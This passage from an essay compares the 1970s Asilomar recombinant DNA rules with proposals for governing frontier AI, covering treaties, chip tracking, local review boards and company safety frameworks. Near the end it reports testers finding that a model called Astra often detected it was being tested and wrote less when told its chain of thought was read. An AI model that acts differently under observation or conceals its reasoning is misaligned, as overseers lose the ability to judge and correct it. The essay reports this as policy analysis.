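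Blue and Hogan apply this criticism to AI, drawing on several scholars of science policy. One of them, Ben Hurlbut, thinks Asilomar reflects a mistaken view of democracy, because the public should help decide what a technology is for, rather than leaving the decision to those who stand to profit from it. He and Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard have proposed a global observatory for gene editing that would bring in a much wider range of views. An essay for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, accepts that scientific self-regulation can win public acquiescence for a while, but argues that it has ended in distrust.

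The objection applies quite well to frontier safety frameworks. Developers choose which severe harms to watch for, and their lists usually leave out job losses, surveillance and the companies' own power. El Español notes another change since the 1970s, which is that the alarm now comes from the owners and heads of technology companies rather than from scientists.

Even people who had been at Asilomar later doubted that it could work again. In 2000 the lawyer Alexander Capron, who had spoken there, organised a meeting to reconsider the conference. According to Blue and Hogan, many of the original organisers came, and participants agreed that the old model no longer fitted. Views on biotechnology had become too polarised, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Berg wrote in 2008 that once company scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late".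 According to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*, he also wrote that a conference seeking consensus on questions as divisive as those of modern biology would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation". Companies already dominate research on the largest AI models, so Berg's view counts against using his conference as a precedent for them.

The organisers defend their narrow agenda by saying it let them finish. Baltimore and Berg both gave this explanation when asked why the conference had worked, and Vermeer agrees that safety questions are easier to settle than ethical ones. They are probably right about the conference, which lasted three and a half days, but an expert meeting did not have to be the only forum.

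Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) proposes the Cambridge review board of 1976 as a better model. Its members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor, and they recommended safeguards much like the scientists' own. The essay credits the board's clear rules with attracting biotechnology companies to the city. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were surely a large part of the attraction, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed. The board is better evidence that ordinary residents can deal with a technical subject if they have time and access to experts on both sides. But it had the NIH Guidelines to work from, and its decision covered one city, while an AI model can reach users far beyond the city where it was trained.

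### The case for an AI treaty

Advocates of a treaty object that the Asilomar approach relies on competitors to restrain themselves. Rodriguez argues that each week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to take its customers, investors and best researchers. So companies may not slow down even if they all want to. According to Axios, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which asked the US government to back an international framework that could slow development.

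*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes tracking advanced chips so that inspectors could find out who was training what. This relies on the largest models requiring huge numbers of these chips, which only a few companies can make. Recombinant DNA research in the 1970s could not be tracked in this way, because a researcher needed only enzymes, plasmids and bacteria that any laboratory could obtain.

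The same proposal cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists will accept bans on research. Scientists did accept them, but the bans were narrow. Grace notes that the signatories of the Berg letter limited their list of experiments partly so that other scientists would accept it. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, would cover the main thing that several of the world's richest companies are trying to build.

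The harder problem is that the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling as methods improve. The proposal would therefore also restrict research that could make the controls useless, such as new ways of making chips that inspectors could not track, and it leaves room to restrict other approaches to AI. Inspectors would then have to look for ideas as well as equipment. Vermeer describes the US government's attempt to control encryption in this way. Export rules slowed its spread but did not keep it from determined users, and they hurt American software companies.

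*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is more optimistic. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway self-improvement by AI, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety work. The economy still roughly doubles every year. The scenario is useful for seeing what a treaty would have to achieve, but it can't show that the two governments would sign one.

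Opponents of a treaty can also cite the recombinant DNA history, since some thirty countries adopted rules without one. But national rules became more alike mostly because the stricter countries relaxed theirs to compete with the laxer ones. That did little harm while the estimated risk was falling. If the risk were real and growing, the same competition would push every country towards the rules of the least careful one.

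### The comparison point by point

| | Recombinant DNA in the mid-1970s | The most advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Mostly universities and public institutes | Private companies |
| What can reach them | Research grants; safety law in Britain | Law, customers, staff and the supply of chips |
| Number of organisations | Dozens, then about 250 laboratories by 1980 | Perhaps a dozen, fewer at the very front |
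| If a safeguard fails | Escaped organisms might spread | Copied weights might spread; agents can act on their own |
| Evidence on risk | Moved towards safety | Has moved towards danger |
| Money and rivalry | Scientific priority; little business yet | Very large revenues; rivalry between the United States and China |
| Checking compliance | Published papers and the word of institutions | Much secrecy, but visible chips and data centres |

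The NIH could withhold a biologist's funding, but no public body can do that to a company that raises its own. Britain is a better precedent here, because its ministers used a general safety law to regulate companies as well as universities. The Cambridge ordinance also covered private laboratories. These compulsory rules are therefore the most useful parts of the history for AI.

Agreement should be easier for AI because fewer organisations need to take part. Six company heads could sign the White House accord in one room, while Asilomar brought together about 150 people and still left out most of the field. But the number of capable developers may grow. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. An agreement among today's leaders would then be effective only until others could build similar systems.

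AI seems to compare worst with recombinant DNA on containment. Secure laboratories and weakened strains of bacteria protected against accidents, and *E. coli* K-12 behaved the same way whether or not anybody was testing it. According to Rodriguez, safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was in a test. When they told it that somebody was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. A developer can't simply copy the biologists' method of testing a strain, measuring its survival and assigning it a containment level, because an AI model's good results may not predict what it will do outside the test.

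Whether new evidence is reassuring matters almost as much as how much of it there is. Biologists started with strict rules and loosened them as the risks came to look smaller, so each revision gave researchers something they wanted. AI developers started with less capable models and promised stricter safeguards later, so they have to give something up at each new threshold, when their models are worth more than ever. Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened parts of their safety frameworks before the summer of 2026.

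Commercial incentives pushed both biologists and AI companies towards fewer limits, but at different times. According to Grace, Berg thought the prospect of commercial products eventually led Congress to lose interest in banning the research. By then the scientists had already agreed on rules, whereas AI companies had investors, customers and government support before they wrote theirs. Countries also competed in the 1970s, but mostly over who would publish first, while American and Chinese officials now treat AI as a matter of national power.

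Compliance would be easier to check for AI than it was for recombinant DNA in some ways, and harder in others. Academic biologists wanted to publish, which eventually exposed most of what they did, while AI companies keep their methods secret. But a large training run needs a data centre full of chips, so inspectors could probably detect one more easily than the NIH could detect a forbidden plasmid, which nobody could have spotted from outside the building. Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the model could do, or whether the company was using it to develop the next one. For that, evaluators need to be inside the company, with more access than the NIH ever sought in ordinary laboratories.

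### Rules that no real hazard tested

The strongest objection to using the guidelines as a precedent for AI is that most gene-splicing experiments turned out to be safe. There would have been no disaster even if everybody had ignored the rules, so the absence of one is weak evidence that the rules worked.

The absence of a disaster is only weak evidence that the rules worked, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that in 1975 there was a 10 per cent chance that the research was dangerous, and that dangerous research would have caused a disaster 80 per cent of the time under useless rules and 20 per cent of the time under good ones. The chance of no disaster was then 92 per cent with useless rules and 98 per cent with good ones. Someone who started out 50 per cent confident that the rules were good should be only about 52 per cent confident after seeing no disaster. If that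 person then learns that the research was safe all along, their confidence should return to 50 per cent.

One reply is that the scientists were right to be careful, given what they knew. Grace points out that even a small chance of a very large harm can justify precautions. This is a good answer to the charge that they were foolish, but it doesn't show that the precautions would have worked.

A better reply is that competing scientists did hold back while they thought the danger might be real, even though nobody knows whether the rules would have contained a dangerous organism. Between July 1974 and February 1975 they gave up experiments they wanted to do, with no law to make them, and what biologists later learned about K-12 doesn't change that. This evidence covers only a few months, however. As the fear faded from 1977, the rules loosened, so nobody found out whether scientists would have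 obeyed strict rules for ten years. The San Francisco group's use of an uncertified plasmid in the race for the insulin gene suggests that some would not have.

Some of the rules covered known dangers, such as toxin genes and DNA from the deadliest pathogens. These were hazardous however safe the K-12 strain turned out to be, and the NIH still controls work with them. The safety record of that work is encouraging, but again it's hard to know how many accidents the rules prevented. The Soviet weapons programme also shows that a government could write strict rules and secretly ignore them.

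Physical containment failed in the same period, when smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham in 1978. Secure laboratories were supposed to hold organisms of this kind, but the precautions at Birmingham existed mainly on paper. Although the laboratory came under a different committee from the one that reviewed gene-splicing, the case is closer to a test of containment with a real hazard than anything in the recombinant DNA record.

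Grace thinks the precautions would have helped somewhat if the organisms had been dangerous, although the weakened bacteria were hardier than their makers believed. How much the precautions would have helped depends on how much harm an escape would do. Suppose organisms escape about once a month and the rules halve that rate. If each escape causes a stomach upset, the rules halve the harm. If the first escape ends civilisation, they delay the end by about a month. To delay it by a century, they would have to prevent all but about one in 1,200 escapes.

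She also asks whether the scientists could have stopped the research altogether if it had looked too dangerous. They could have moved experiments into stricter categories, and they did ban a few. But many of them wanted to continue their work and avoid outside regulation, and some believed that nobody should ever restrict science. She thinks it is unclear whether a shared sense of moderate public risk, without strong evidence, would have overcome this resistance.

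AI developers have begun to face a version of this question, with evidence that the danger is real. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and in November it delayed its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI stopped its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was very good at hacking, then released the model.
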